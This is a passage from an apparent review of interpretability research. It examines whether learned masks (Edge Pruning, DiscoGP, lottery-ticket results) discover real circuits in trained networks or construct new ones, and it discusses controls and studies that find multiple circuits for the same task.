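Gradient descent learned each mask by adjusting every weight's probability of staying in the network. The best learned masks did almost as well as ordinary training.

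Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, got similar results on ImageNet, a much harder set of photographs. They gave every weight a score, kept the highest-scoring 30% in each layer, and trained only the scores. In a Wide ResNet-50, an image classifier with 69 million weights, this left 20.6 million random weights that classified 73.3% of images correctly. A smaller classifier, ResNet-34, reached the same accuracy with 21.8 million trained weights.

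The result depended on the kind of random weights. The weights in each layer all had the same size and differed only in sign; with Gaussian weights, accuracy was 68%. A fully trained Wide ResNet-50 reached 78.1%. In Ramanujan and colleagues' experiments, masks worked best when they kept between 30% and 70% of the weights. They attribute this to the number of possible masks, which is largest when half the weights are kept and so gives the search the most options.

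### Making one weight out of many random ones

These experiments suggested a strong form of the lottery ticket hypothesis, in which a large enough random network contains a subnetwork that performs well without any training. Malach, Yehudai and colleagues proved a version of it in *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2020). They showed that a random network can be pruned to approximate any target network with ReLU neurons and bounded weights. If the random network is twice as deep as the target and wide enough, then with high probability it contains a subnetwork whose output is within any chosen error of the target's on all inputs of bounded size. The number of weights in this subnetwork is only a constant multiple of the number in the target.

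Their proof relies on having so many random weights that some happen to be close to each target weight. A random number between −1 and 1 lands within ε of a chosen value with probability about ε, so the network needs on the order of 1/ε candidates for each weight, or about a thousand for an error of 0.001.

*Optimal Lottery Tickets via SubsetSum* (Pensia, Nagle and colleagues, 2020) gives a construction that needs far fewer random weights, because it adds several together to approximate each target weight. Suppose the target weight is 0.45 and the random weights are 0.61, −0.37, 0.22, −0.83 and 0.09. The closest single weight is 0.61, which is off by 0.16. But 0.61 − 0.37 + 0.22 = 0.46, which is off by 0.01.

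A list of n numbers has 2ⁿ subsets and so up to 2ⁿ different sums. Each extra number doubles the number of subsets and roughly halves the gaps between neighbouring sums. Finding a subset whose sum is within ε of a target therefore takes only about a constant times log₂(1/ε) random numbers. For an error of 0.001, the logarithm is about 10.

In a network, the random numbers are the strengths of parallel paths from one neuron to another, and the mask determines which paths are kept. ReLU sets negative values to zero, so the construction uses one group of paths for positive inputs and another for negative ones, based on the identity wx = ReLU(wx) − ReLU(−wx). Repeating this for every weight gives a random network wider than the target by only a logarithmic factor.

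Pensia and colleagues also proved a nearly matching lower bound for networks with two layers. Some such limit must exist because ten on-or-off choices can produce at most 1,024 different values. The mask stores the digits of the weight, much as a trained network stores them in the weight itself. *A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that later work extended the proofs to convolutional and residual networks.

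The theorems guarantee that a good mask exists, but they don't guarantee that a search will find it. Malach and colleagues showed that finding the best mask is computationally hard in general, although gradient descent evidently finds good ones in practice. They also showed that the choice of what to mask matters a great deal. Removing whole neurons from a two-layer network is only as powerful as leaving the first layer random and training the second, an approach that can't efficiently imitate even a single ReLU neuron. Circuit searches often mask larger units than individual weights, so we can't apply results about weight masks directly to them.

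### How much freedom a circuit search has

A good example of a circuit search is Edge Pruning, which Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, applied to GPT-2 small. They freeze the model's weights and give every edge a number z between 0 and 1. Each edge then carries

z × (original activation) + (1 − z) × (counterfactual activation)

Gradient descent adjusts the z values to bring the circuit's output close to the full model's, while a sparsity term pushes most of them toward 0. At the end, the researchers round each z to 0 or 1. The procedure closely resembles those Zhou and Ramanujan used on random weights, except that here the weights are already trained and the mask covers edges between attention heads and MLPs.

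We can measure the freedom in such a search by counting the possible masks. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, according to a formula that Wei, Dunbar and Penn (2026) give in *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models*. One of Bhaskar and colleagues' circuits leaves out 96.44% of the edges and so keeps about 1,160. If p is the fraction kept, the number of bits needed to specify which edges those are is roughly

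32,491 × [−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)] ≈ 7,200

There are about 2⁷²⁰⁰ circuits of this size. For the IOI task, Bhaskar and colleagues trained their masks on 200 sentences. Recording only whether the circuit prefers the right name in each sentence gives at most 200 bits. There are far more masks than patterns of right and wrong answers, so a high score on the training sentences alone would be weak evidence that pruning found the circuit rather than built it.

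A standard bound from learning theory leads to the same conclusion. If an investigator uses n random examples to choose among 2ᵏ masks, then with 95% probability the chosen mask's accuracy on those examples overstates its true accuracy by no more than

√((k ln 2 + 3) / 2n)

With k = 7,200 and n = 200 examples, the bound is 350 percentage points, which rules out nothing. With n = 100,000, it is 16 points.

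Both calculations describe the worst case. Many masks behave almost identically, and most would ruin the output. Edge Pruning also compares the probabilities of all possible next tokens, so each sentence provides more than one bit. Bhaskar and colleagues found that more data helped only a little. Going from 200 training sentences to 100,000 lowered the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the circuit's and the model's output probabilities from 0.25 to 0.20, where 0 means they are identical. The search therefore probably made little use of its freedom to memorize sentences.

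A method can have more freedom in choosing a circuit even when it keeps a smaller percentage of the model. In CodeLlama-13B, a code-writing model much larger than GPT-2, Edge Pruning kept 1,041 of 3.87 million edges for a task about true and false expressions. That is only 0.03% of the edges, but specifying which ones takes about 13,800 bits, nearly twice as many as in GPT-2. Masks on individual weights allow far more freedom. Specifying a mask that keeps 1.7% of the weights takes about 124,000 bits for every million weights in the model.

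### Testing a learned circuit

A circuit with high faithfulness is sufficient for the task, but this doesn't show that the full model normally uses it. Ramanujan and colleagues pruned a random network that could not classify photographs into a subnetwork that could. Investigators need other controls to tell whether pruning found a circuit or built it.

The easiest check is to test the circuit on inputs that the search didn't use. Bhaskar and colleagues note that earlier studies had graded circuits on the same examples they used to find them. They tested theirs on 36,084 new IOI sentences. Wei and colleagues also used held-out data, as did Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) in *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, which learns masks over whole blocks, attention heads and neurons at once. Held-out data can rule out a mask that has merely memorized its training sentences,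 but not a new solution that works in general, since Ramanujan and colleagues also measured accuracy on held-out images. And because Bhaskar and colleagues drew their training and test sentences from the same 30 templates, their test gives little evidence about other ways of phrasing the task.

A more direct control is to run the same search on a randomized network. Faithfulness makes little sense for such a network, so the comparison has to use accuracy on the task. Wei and colleagues did this for HuBERT and Wav2Vec 2.0, two models pretrained on speech recordings. Their method, DiscoGP, learns masks over both weights and edges. They attached a small classifier, called a head, to each model's output. The results below are for HuBERT on held-out recordings, with a random head on both masked versions and a trained head on the full model.

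| Task | Full pretrained model | Masked pretrained model | Masked random model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voiced or unvoiced consonant | 94.1% | 96.8% | 86.5% |
| Which of 15 vowels | 79.8% | 88.0% | 77.3% |
| Which of 24 consonants | 78.2% | 85.0% | 57.4% |
| Spoken keyword | 97.8% | 93.9% | 79.7% |
| Speaker's emotion | 63.4% | 63.5% | 58.4% |
| Real or fake speech | 95% | 93% | 89% |

Wei and colleagues emphasize that the random model did worse, often by about 10 percentage points and sometimes by up to 25. They conclude that the circuits reflect computation learned in pretraining. The gap shows that pretraining helped, but the accuracies in the last column are also high. Guessing among 15 vowels would give about 7%, so the masked random model achieved nearly nine tenths of the masked pretrained model's above-chance accuracy. On this task, masking alone could build most of a classifier. The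 figures for fake speech are harder to interpret, because about 89% of the recordings in that dataset are fake and a model could match that score by always answering "fake".

The masked models also often did better than the full one. In Wav2Vec 2.0, the full pretrained model had 55.3% accuracy on vowels, while the masked one had about 85%. Even the masked random model scored 74.3%. A circuit that does a task much better than the model can't be a straightforward account of how the model does it. Wei and colleagues suggest that learning the mask may adapt the model in a way somewhat like fine-tuning. This is the concern with learned masks in general.

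Beating a random network is also a weaker test than it seems. A trained network contains parts that copy words, compare them and track their positions, which would all be more useful than random weights for building a new circuit. A mask could combine these parts into a solution that the model never uses and still score well above the random control.

An investigator can test whether the model uses the circuit by measuring completeness, which means ablating the circuit and testing the rest of the model. If the search built its solution from parts that normally do something else, the model may still be able to do the task without them. Bhaskar and colleagues ran a partial version of this test, ablating each edge of a circuit separately in both the full model and the circuit. Every edge that was important in the model was also important in the circuit, but some edges mattered slightly in the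 circuit and not at all in the model. These could be backups that the model seldom needs, or pieces of a solution that the search put together. The test covered only edges inside the circuit, so it couldn't reveal important edges that the search had missed.

DiscoGP includes this control in its objective through a loss term that rewards a mask when the rest of the model fails at the task. This discourages the search from leaving out a second solution, but it makes that failure weaker as independent evidence. The search could satisfy the term by including a few connections on which almost everything depends.

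A fourth control is to choose the circuit by attribution, without optimizing a mask. Ranking units and keeping the top k leaves the investigator little to adjust except k, so there is much less opportunity to build a circuit. Arora and colleagues used such a ranking to find 200 neurons for subject-verb agreement, so their method is unlikely to have built that circuit.

Bhaskar and colleagues compared Edge Pruning with edge attribution patching (EAP), a gradient-based ranking, and with ACDC, which tests edges one at a time. With 96.6% of the edges removed, the circuits' KL divergence from the model on IOI was 0.25 for Edge Pruning, 0.92 for ACDC and 3.47 for EAP. Choosing between the two names at random would give a divergence of about 0.69. The three methods' results differed less on simpler tasks and with less pruning.

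The large gap on IOI has two possible explanations. Edge Pruning may be better at finding the circuit, because EAP scores each edge separately and can miss edges that matter only in combination. Or Edge Pruning may do better because it builds a circuit. This control is most useful when attribution does well, because then the result can be explained without supposing that optimization created it.

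### What to put in place of the pruned parts

Haider and colleagues also warn, citing the strong lottery ticket hypothesis, that a search using zero or mean ablation "might simply learn a new solution". They therefore use counterfactual ablation, as Edge Pruning does. This substitutes activations that favour the wrong answer, so the circuit has to contain whatever distinguishes the right one.

Haider and colleagues' comparison on GPT-2 shows why accuracy alone is a poor guide to whether a circuit behaves like the full model. On IOI, DiscoGP's circuit chose the right name 93% of the time and Edge Pruning's 95%. But only Edge Pruning's circuit gave outputs resembling the full model's, with a KL divergence of 0.17 compared with 6.69 for DiscoGP. They caution that direct comparison is limited because DiscoGP uses zero ablation and Edge Pruning does not.

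The pruning objective matters for the same reason. Edge Pruning rewards a circuit only for matching the model's outputs, including its mistakes. Haider and colleagues add a reward for preferring the correct answer, which could make the circuit more accurate than the model. Neither objective requires the circuit to reach its outputs by the same steps as the model. Bhaskar and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfectly faithful circuit can misrepresent the model's computation.

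### Shuffling the mask

An investigator should also check whether it matters which individual weights a mask keeps. *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2020) tested this for four methods that prune a network before training it. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights, while SNIP, GraSP and SynFlow use gradients to score the weights. The researchers shuffled each mask within layers, which changed which weights remained but not how many remained in each layer. They then trained the networks as usual.

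"Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization: Why Are We Missing the Mark?" reports that randomly shuffling SNIP's masks within each layer left accuracy the same or improved it. Accuracy also held up when the masks were kept but new initial weights were drawn. The useful information in these masks was therefore the fraction of weights to keep in each layer, which is about 20 numbers for a network with 20 layers. Nearly all of a list of the particular weights SNIP kept would have been irrelevant to the result, even though the list would have looked like a discovery about the network. Shuffling did reduce accuracy when the masks came from magnitude pruning after training.

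*Sanity-Checking Pruning Methods* (2020) confirmed this by choosing the fractions in advance and pruning at random within each layer. The resulting networks matched or beat those from existing methods that prune before training. Singh and Liu (2021) offer a partial explanation in *Why is Pruning at Initialization Immune to Reinitializing and Shuffling?* They found that shuffling barely changes the distribution of the remaining weights, whereas random pruning across the whole network changes it several times as much.

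*Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* (Arora and Teuscher, 2025) describes masks that are chosen early in training but do lose accuracy when shuffled. The method learns a mask by gradient descent shortly after training begins, so the search can account for how weights work together. A small image classifier with 98.6% of its weights removed this way reached 80.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 62.6% to 70.2% for GraSP, SNIP and SynFlow.

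The same test would take little compute to run on a circuit. If a circuit still worked after someone shuffled its edges within each layer, its diagram would contain little information beyond the number of edges per layer. But the search can also build a circuit that stops working when its edges are shuffled. Zhou and colleagues' masks on untrained weights, for example, depended on exactly which weights they kept, and random masks on the same networks gave chance accuracy.

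### The constraint from trained weights

Researchers who use learned masks have a good reply to the comparison with random networks. An edge mask can't change anything inside an attention head or an MLP, and training has already fixed what those parts do. The mask also contains too little information to build an arbitrary network. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges to switch on or off, so a mask holds at most 32,491 bits, whereas specifying a million weights to ten bits each would take ten million. Ramanujan and colleagues had 69 million choices. The strong lottery ticket theorems therefore give no reason to think that an edge mask could make GPT-2 perform any arbitrary task. They don't settle whether a mask could build a solution to a task as simple as IOI, which may need very little information.

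Edge Pruning has also passed a test with known answers. Bhaskar and colleagues ran it on two small transformers that a program called Tracr had compiled from written instructions. One reverses a list, and the other calculates the proportion of x's in a sequence. Edge Pruning recovered both circuits perfectly. This shows that the search can find a real circuit, but these models have only two or three layers and probably few spare components from which pruning could build an alternative.

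The circuits are fairly stable too. Bhaskar and colleagues ran the search on GPT-2 with 12 random seeds and compared every pair of circuits. The Jaccard index, the measure of overlap that Li and Subramani also used, was generally between 0.5 and 0.7. For circuits of equal size, that means sharing between two thirds and about four fifths of their edges. Random circuits that kept 2.5% of the edges, the target for IOI, would share only 2.5% of theirs. Haider and colleagues also found that their circuits in a Llama model were highly consistent across five seeds. Attention heads in their IOI circuit had roles similar to the ones that researchers had earlier identified by hand in GPT-2.

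This much agreement makes it unlikely that the search picks arbitrarily among 2⁷²⁰⁰ equally good masks. But the seed changes only where the search starts, not the weights, the training sentences or the objective, so a search that builds its solution could build a similar one every time. Repeating the seed test on a randomized GPT-2 would show how much agreement to expect from a search that only builds its solution.

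In the CodeLlama experiment, Bhaskar and colleagues searched for one circuit using written instructions and another using worked examples in the prompt. The two circuits shared 653 edges, 63% of the smaller circuit, when less than one would be expected by chance. With only the shared edges, the model answered 72.5% of the instruction prompts correctly, compared with 82% for the full model. Agreement between searches on different prompts is better evidence that the shared edges belong to the model than agreement between searches that differ only in seed. The edges that differ are harder to explain. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that some may be redundant. If so, a search designed to avoid the first circuit might find another that works as well.

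## Searching for a second circuit that does the same job

A small circuit that does a task on its own may be only one of several that could. The surest way to find out is to test every possible circuit, which is feasible only in a very small network. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, did this with a network trained to compute XOR.

Their network had two hidden layers of three neurons, which gives it 18 connections and 262,144 possible sets of connections, or circuits. The researchers ran the circuits with everything else removed, and 85 of them gave the right answer every time. They then tried to interpret these 85 by assigning each neuron a logic gate whose values matched its activations. XOR can be broken down in more than one way, since "a or b, but not both" gives the same answers as "a without b, or b without a". The 85 circuits had 45,543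 valid interpretations in total, an average of 535.8 per circuit.

Méloux and colleagues also started from the algorithm instead. They chose two algorithms for XOR and looked for groups of neurons that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps, even under intervention. This didn't single out one explanation either, because both algorithms fitted the network perfectly, in 159 different ways altogether.

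The number of circuit interpretations also grew quickly with the size of the network. With two neurons in each hidden layer, the median was 38. With five it was 910,000, and no network had only one interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates. This leaves some doubt about how the numbers would extend to language models, which are far larger but also do many more tasks with the same weights.

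These totals don't show how different the circuits are. Adding an irrelevant connection to a working circuit produces another working circuit, so the 85 could be variations on a few. Evidence for two separate mechanisms would require two working circuits with little in common.

### Two IOI circuits with 96 shared edges

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched for such pairs in GPT-2 small. They used DiscoGP to learn a mask over edges, with every edge outside the circuit set to zero. After finding one circuit, they ran the search again with an extra penalty:

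overlap penalty = (λ/E) × Σ pₑ

E is the number of edges in the model, and the sum runs over the edges of the first circuit. Each pₑ is a number between 0 and 1 that rises as the search moves toward keeping edge e, and λ sets the penalty's strength. The other parts of the objective stayed the same, including DiscoGP's reward for leaving the rest of the model unable to do the task.

| | Circuit A | Circuit B |
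|---|---|---|
| Edges | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| IOI accuracy of the circuit alone | 100% | 100% |
| IOI accuracy of the model without the circuit | 46.2% | 45.8% |

The circuits share only 96 edges, so their Jaccard index is 96/2,351, or 4.1%. Chen and colleagues describe this as close to chance. With GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges, two random circuits of these sizes would share about

1,158 × 1,289 / 32,491 ≈ 46

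edges, which is an overlap of 1.9%. The real circuits share twice as many, even though the penalty discouraged it. On eight other tasks, which included grammar tests and completing the documentation of Python functions, the overlap was between 5.1% and 11.0%. For circuits of the sizes the researchers usually found on those tasks, chance would give only 0.6% to 1.6%. The circuits are very different, but they are not independent draws from the model's edges.

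Much of the difference came from the penalty. Two ordinary DiscoGP runs with different random seeds overlapped by 18.5% on IOI. The objective also matters, which helps explain why Edge Pruning looked so stable across seeds. When Chen and colleagues ran Edge Pruning with its usual goal of matching the model's full output, the least similar pair of IOI circuits overlapped by 34%. When the circuits only had to favour the right name, which many more circuits can do, the lowest overlap fell to 6.4%.

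Chen and colleagues then collected 20 circuits for IOI, again with the penalty. The circuits averaged 929 edges and 99.6% accuracy. Only 11 edges appeared in all 20, while 7,382 appeared in at least one. The researchers take this as evidence that the searches don't converge on a common core.

The circuits found by the searches overlap more than chance would predict. Twenty random circuits of this size would together cover about 14,300 edges, nearly twice as many as the real ones did, and would almost certainly have no edge common to all of them. The real circuits had 11 edges in common, which did the task with over 90% accuracy on their own. The other edges, more than 900 per circuit, varied between searches.

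### A circuit of three edges

Chen and colleagues tested smaller and smaller subsets of those 11 edges until they had a circuit of three edges. It runs from the input to the MLP in the first layer, then to one attention head in the eleventh layer, and then to the output. This circuit alone had 86.7% accuracy on IOI.

They then removed its edges from the full model, leaving everything else in place:

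| Edges removed | IOI accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Any one | 99.8–99.9% |
| Any two | 31.3–31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

No single edge is indispensable, and Chen and colleagues conclude that even this tiny circuit has no essential component. But the model does depend on the three edges as a group, because removing any two drops accuracy well below the 50% expected from guessing. These results are also hard to explain if the edges form a simple chain, since cutting one link should then do as much damage as cutting all three. The edges must do more in the full model than form this path.

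The chain may also do the task in an unusual way. An attention head's queries and keys determine which tokens it reads, and its values determine what it reads from them. The three-edge circuit supplies the head with values only, so the sentence can't affect which tokens the head reads, and it probably averages over all of them. That could still be enough for IOI, where the wrong name occurs twice and the right one once. If the head lowers the score of every name it reads, it will lower the repeated name's score more. In normal operation the sentence can affect which tokens the head reads, so the circuit's success doesn't show that the model uses the head in this way.

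DiscoGP found no IOI circuit with more than 80% accuracy when all three edges were forbidden during the search. After splitting the task in two by the order of the names, the researchers did find sparse, accurate circuits without those edges, which they treat as evidence that the edges can be avoided. However, splitting the task makes it much easier. In one half, which has sentences like "When Anna and Tom left the office, Tom handed the keys to", the answer is always the first name, and in the other half it is always the second. A circuit for one half could therefore succeed by position alone, without working out which name is repeated.

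### Whether the model uses both circuits

Circuits A and B each do the task alone, but this doesn't establish that the model contains two working mechanisms for it. Removing A leaves 1,193 of B's 1,289 edges (93%) in place. If B could do the task by itself within the model, we would expect the model to keep much of its accuracy. Instead, accuracy falls to 46%, about the level of guessing.

Removing A may have broken the model because A and B share edges. All 20 circuits in the longer run contained the 11 common edges, including the three-edge chain, so A and B probably contain the chain too. Removing A would then remove the chain, which is enough on its own to break the model. In that case, the failure doesn't show whether the model uses the other thousand or so edges in A.

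Another possibility is that a circuit can succeed alone without being sufficient when the rest of the model is running. Suppose A and B each add 2 to the right name's advantage over the wrong one, and all the other edges together subtract 3. The outcomes would be:

| What is running | Advantage of the right name | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 2 + 2 − 3 = 1 | Right |
| A alone, or B alone | 2 | Right |
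| Model without A, or without B | 2 − 3 = −1 | Wrong |

This reproduces all the results for the two circuits, but the model needs both. Zero ablation makes each circuit look sufficient because it also removes the effect of edges that push the model away from the right answer.

Chen and colleagues maintain that their circuits are "already present and active during standard model operation", and point out that removing either one destroys the model's performance. This shows that each circuit contains something the model needs, but not whether either is sufficient while the rest of the model is running. A more direct test would remove only the 1,062 edges that A doesn't share with B. If the model still did the task, there would be much stronger evidence that B is an alternative.

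### Backup heads and the hydra effect

Part of the dispute is about when the alternatives are active. As Chen and colleagues recount, the original study of IOI in GPT-2 found attention heads that copy the right name to the output, along with backup heads that stay mostly inactive until someone ablates the main ones. Later work on the hydra effect similarly found, in another setting, that when researchers ablated an important head or layer, other components took over part of its function.

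Suppose one head normally adds 3 to the right name's score and its backup adds 0. When an investigator ablates the main head, the backup starts to add 2.5. The score falls by only 0.5, so the main head looks unimportant. Now suppose that both heads always add 3, and that 3 is enough for the right answer. Ablating one head leaves the answer unchanged, but the other head still adds 3, as it did before. Measuring the second head's contribution before ablating anything shows whether it is redundant in normal operation or a backup that acts only after damage.

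Chen and colleagues say that backups can't explain their results because their circuits are always active. But testing B means setting nearly all of A's edges to zero, which is the kind of damage that triggers backup heads. So some of B could be backups, and its performance in isolation can't rule this out.

### The theorem and its assumptions

Chen and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason to expect many circuits. Like the subset-sum argument about random networks, it relies on counting combinations:

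1. Treat each edge as adding a fixed amount to the model's output scores on every prompt, so that a circuit's effect is the sum of its edges' effects.
2. Divide the range of possible effects into small boxes. If there are more circuits than boxes, at least two circuits must fall into the same box and have nearly the same effect. If there are enough circuits per box, some pair in the same box will have few edges in common.
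3. If the full model prefers its answer by a margin of γ, and a circuit changes every score by less than γ/2, the circuit gives the same answer.

The argument leaves out the model's normalization layers and assumes that the effects of edges add up, at least approximately, which is a strong assumption when a circuit omits 96% of the edges. The third step also requires the circuits to have nearly the same scores as the full model, which the theorem assumes. The counting argument shows only that two circuits resemble each other, since two circuits that fail in the same way would also fall into the same box.

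There may also be too few circuits for the counting argument to work. The proof uses a simplified graph with one edge for each attention head and MLP, which gives 12 × 13 = 156 edges for GPT-2 small and at most 2¹⁵⁶ circuits. If each output score can take ten distinguishable values, then 24 prompts with two scores each give 10⁴⁸ boxes, which is more than the number of circuits. The theorem makes it plausible that different circuits can have the same effect, but doesn't establish that GPT-2 has several faithful circuits for IOI.

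### Different edges for the same copying task

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues asked whether circuits with different edges also compute different things. They used a copying task in which a model sees six words, ten unrelated words and then the first five words again, and has to supply the sixth. They ran ACDC on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, under five conditions. Four conditions each used words from one band of frequency in the training data, from rare to common, and the fifth used words from all four bands. Three extractions for each model and condition gave 75 circuits.

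The researchers tested whether the edges found in only one condition's circuit helped specifically with that condition's words. They started with the edges common to all five conditions, added the edges unique to one, and compared the gain in accuracy on that condition's words with the gain on words from the other conditions.

| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Gain on other conditions, as a share of the gain on its own |
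|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 79.5% | 76.3% | 81% |
| Pythia-160M | 58.9% | 55.7% | 93% |
| Pythia-410M | 44.6% | 43.0% | 96% |
| Pythia-1B | 47.8% | 46.5% | 94% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 38.5% | 36.6% | 97% |

Edges that seemed specific to rare words helped almost as much with common ones. Repeated extractions gave quite different circuits even with the same kind of word. In the largest model, only 21–27% of edges appeared in all three extractions for a given kind of word, yet the circuits did about as well on one another's test data as on their own.

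The circuits were not fully interchangeable. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits found with rarer words were 92% accurate on more common words, but those found with more common words were only 72% accurate on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the difference to size, since the rare-word circuits had more edges.

In Pythia-1.4B, the edges common to all five conditions recovered only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy. Adding the edges that appeared in at least three conditions closed at least 99% of the remaining gap in every model above 70 million parameters. The copying mechanism therefore seems to use a stable set of edges, although any one search may miss some of them.

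The heads in this pool had recognizable roles. Models usually copy a repeated sequence in two steps. First, one head records which token came before each position. Then another, called an induction head, uses this record to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. In Pythia-1.4B, 25 heads attended to the word to be copied, and all of them were in the core shared by every condition.

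Two further experiments support the view that the computation is the same. In the first, the researchers replaced the model's activations at the final position with those from a sequence of words in another frequency band. In the four larger models, the output then followed the second sequence at least 94% of the time. In the second, they trained small transformers to follow two different rules, and direct ablation showed that the rules depended on different components. The same pipeline detected that difference, so it can detect separate mechanisms when they exist.

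This is stronger evidence of a common mechanism than similar accuracy alone. But the task is very simple, and the circuits specify edges between whole components, so the researchers could have missed differences at particular token positions or in features inside a head. The circuits also depend on the type of ablation. The researchers found them using counterfactual ablation, and circuits in the three largest models dropped to near-zero accuracy under zero ablation. Chen and colleagues' circuits, by contrast, had to work under zero ablation from the start.

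### Testing every subset of 12 neurons

In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) examined the related claim that a particular group of neurons is responsible for an answer. A group of 12 neurons has only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz could test them all.

In the first experiment, Qwen3-0.6B chose between two possible capitals for a country. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while doing the same to 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' activations with their values from other questions had almost no effect either. The activations were typically about 2.5 in size and varied by only about 0.12 between questions, so setting them to zero had removed a nearly constant signal rather than information about a particular country. In 8 of the 10 questions, two subsets with no neurons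 in common could each produce at least half the full effect.

The removal of circuit A from GPT-2 also used zero ablation, so it may have the same problem. Part of the fall to 46% could come from losing constant signals, and counterfactual ablation would help show how much.

The second experiment used two-step questions. For example, when asked who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*, a model should answer "Scar". Yavuz took the activations of 12 neurons from a simpler question, whose answer was "Simba", and inserted them while the model answered the two-step question. Across three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, this made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases, while using random neurons never did. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer.

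Such alternatives were more common when the model was less sure of its original answer. They existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the right answer led by less than 4, but in only 4 of the 13 where it led by more. Yavuz chose the cutoff after seeing some of the data and treats the result as exploratory.

Some of this pattern follows from arithmetic, because the neurons' effects roughly add up. Suppose each of the 12 neurons shifts the preference by 1. If the right answer leads by 3, any four neurons are enough to change it, and the group contains three separate sets of four. If the right answer leads by 7, it takes eight neurons, and the group is too small to contain two separate sets of eight. Other sets could still exist outside the group. Also, the experiment tests which neurons can change an answer, which is a weaker property than being able to do the task.

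### Every subset of 14 attention heads

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, searched exhaustively for IOI circuits made of whole attention heads. They studied GPT-2 small and five models with the same architecture whose training differed only in the random seed. For each model, they took the 14 most influential heads and tested all 16,384 subsets on 2,048 pairs of sentences. The sentences in a pair differed only in which name was repeated, so they had different answers. They ran the model on one sentence but replaced the chosen heads' outputs at the last token with those from the other sentence. A subset passed if this switched the model's preference to the other sentence's answer more than 90% of the time.

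No single head passed in any model. The researchers also checked all 10,296 pairs among each model's 144 heads. No pair passed in GPT-2 small, but exactly one did in each of the other five models. In GPT-2 small, exactly one set of three heads passed.

This is the best evidence so far that part of a mechanism can be both small and unique, but the test differs from Chen and colleagues'. When He and colleagues transplant two heads, the other 142 still run and favour the original answer. The two heads therefore have to outweigh the rest of the model, whereas circuits A and B only had to work with the rest of the model silenced. If one set of heads usually outweighs the rest, a set drawn from the remaining heads will usually fail to, so the test is unlikely to find two solutions with no heads in common. It could still have found two overlapping pairs, but there were none.

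The result covers only the computation at the last token. Heads at earlier positions have to identify which name is repeated, and that part of the computation could still be done in many ways. Larger sets can also pass the test, so the set is unique only if it must be the smallest.

He and colleagues trained 30 small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, to track whether they had seen an odd or even number of ones. All 30 had perfect accuracy, but the smallest sufficient set of hidden units had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. Networks that behave identically can therefore have circuits of different sizes, but this doesn't show whether any one network has several circuits.

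Sizes like these are sensitive to the threshold. At a threshold of 95%, one of the GPT-2 models went from needing two heads to three and back to two late in training, while its accuracy hardly changed. Small samples also cause errors. If the best set is really half a percentage point below the threshold, an investigator who tests every candidate set on the same 100 sentences and reports any that passes will be wrong 38% of the time.

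### No canonical circuit, or one mechanism in too much detail

Chen and colleagues interpret their results to mean that the model's behaviour on a task comes from a dense collection of competing and partly redundant mechanisms. They think each search returns one of many sparse subsets that happen to be sufficient, so no sparse circuit is *the* mechanism for the task. On this view, the sparsity comes mainly from the search method.

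Bayat Makou and colleagues' results suggest that there may be one mechanism, and that edges describe it in too much detail. For example, a head might write the correct name into the residual stream, and the name could reach the output directly or through either of two later MLPs. Three circuits could each keep a different route. Their edges after that head would differ, but the head would do the same job in all three.

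The overlap between A and B in GPT-2 offers only weak support for this. They share few edges, but their sets of attention heads and MLPs have a Jaccard index of 64%. Chance alone would give about 54%, because A contains 68% of these components and B contains 73%. Circuits agree more easily when they are compared in coarser units, as Li and Subramani found when component circuits for different tasks were largely the same. The copying heads in Pythia and the unique sets of heads in the GPT-2 models are better evidence, because those findings are specific enough that they could have been wrong.

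Each interpretation could be right about a different part of a computation. For IOI, the final step seems to depend on two or three heads, while the edges that carry information to and from them may be largely interchangeable. If so, it would be reasonable to say that a few heads move the right name to the output, but not that the model's mechanism consists of 1,158 particular edges.

Whether an investigator needs a unique circuit depends on the purpose. Méloux and colleagues note that several incompatible explanations may all be good enough to predict or change a model's behaviour, and that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that make identical predictions. But someone who wants to say where a model performs a task, or that nothing else in the model can do it, needs to search for other circuits. If the search finds one, comparing the two circuits' activations would help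 show whether they are separate mechanisms or two descriptions of the same one.

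## Training that makes a network sparse on purpose

Most of the circuits described so far come from networks whose developers did nothing to make them sparse. Some developers do train for sparsity, and in those networks we know the sparsity comes from training. It is less clear whether a small circuit found in such a network describes the network correctly, or whether we can learn anything about ordinary networks from it.

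### Concentrated attributions as a training target

Researchers usually compute attributions after training. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, put them into the training objective instead, and called the added term an attribution prior. One of their priors rewards a network for relying on few of its inputs. Training minimises

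prediction error − 2λG

where G is the Gini coefficient of the inputs' average attributions, ignoring signs, and λ sets the strength of the reward.

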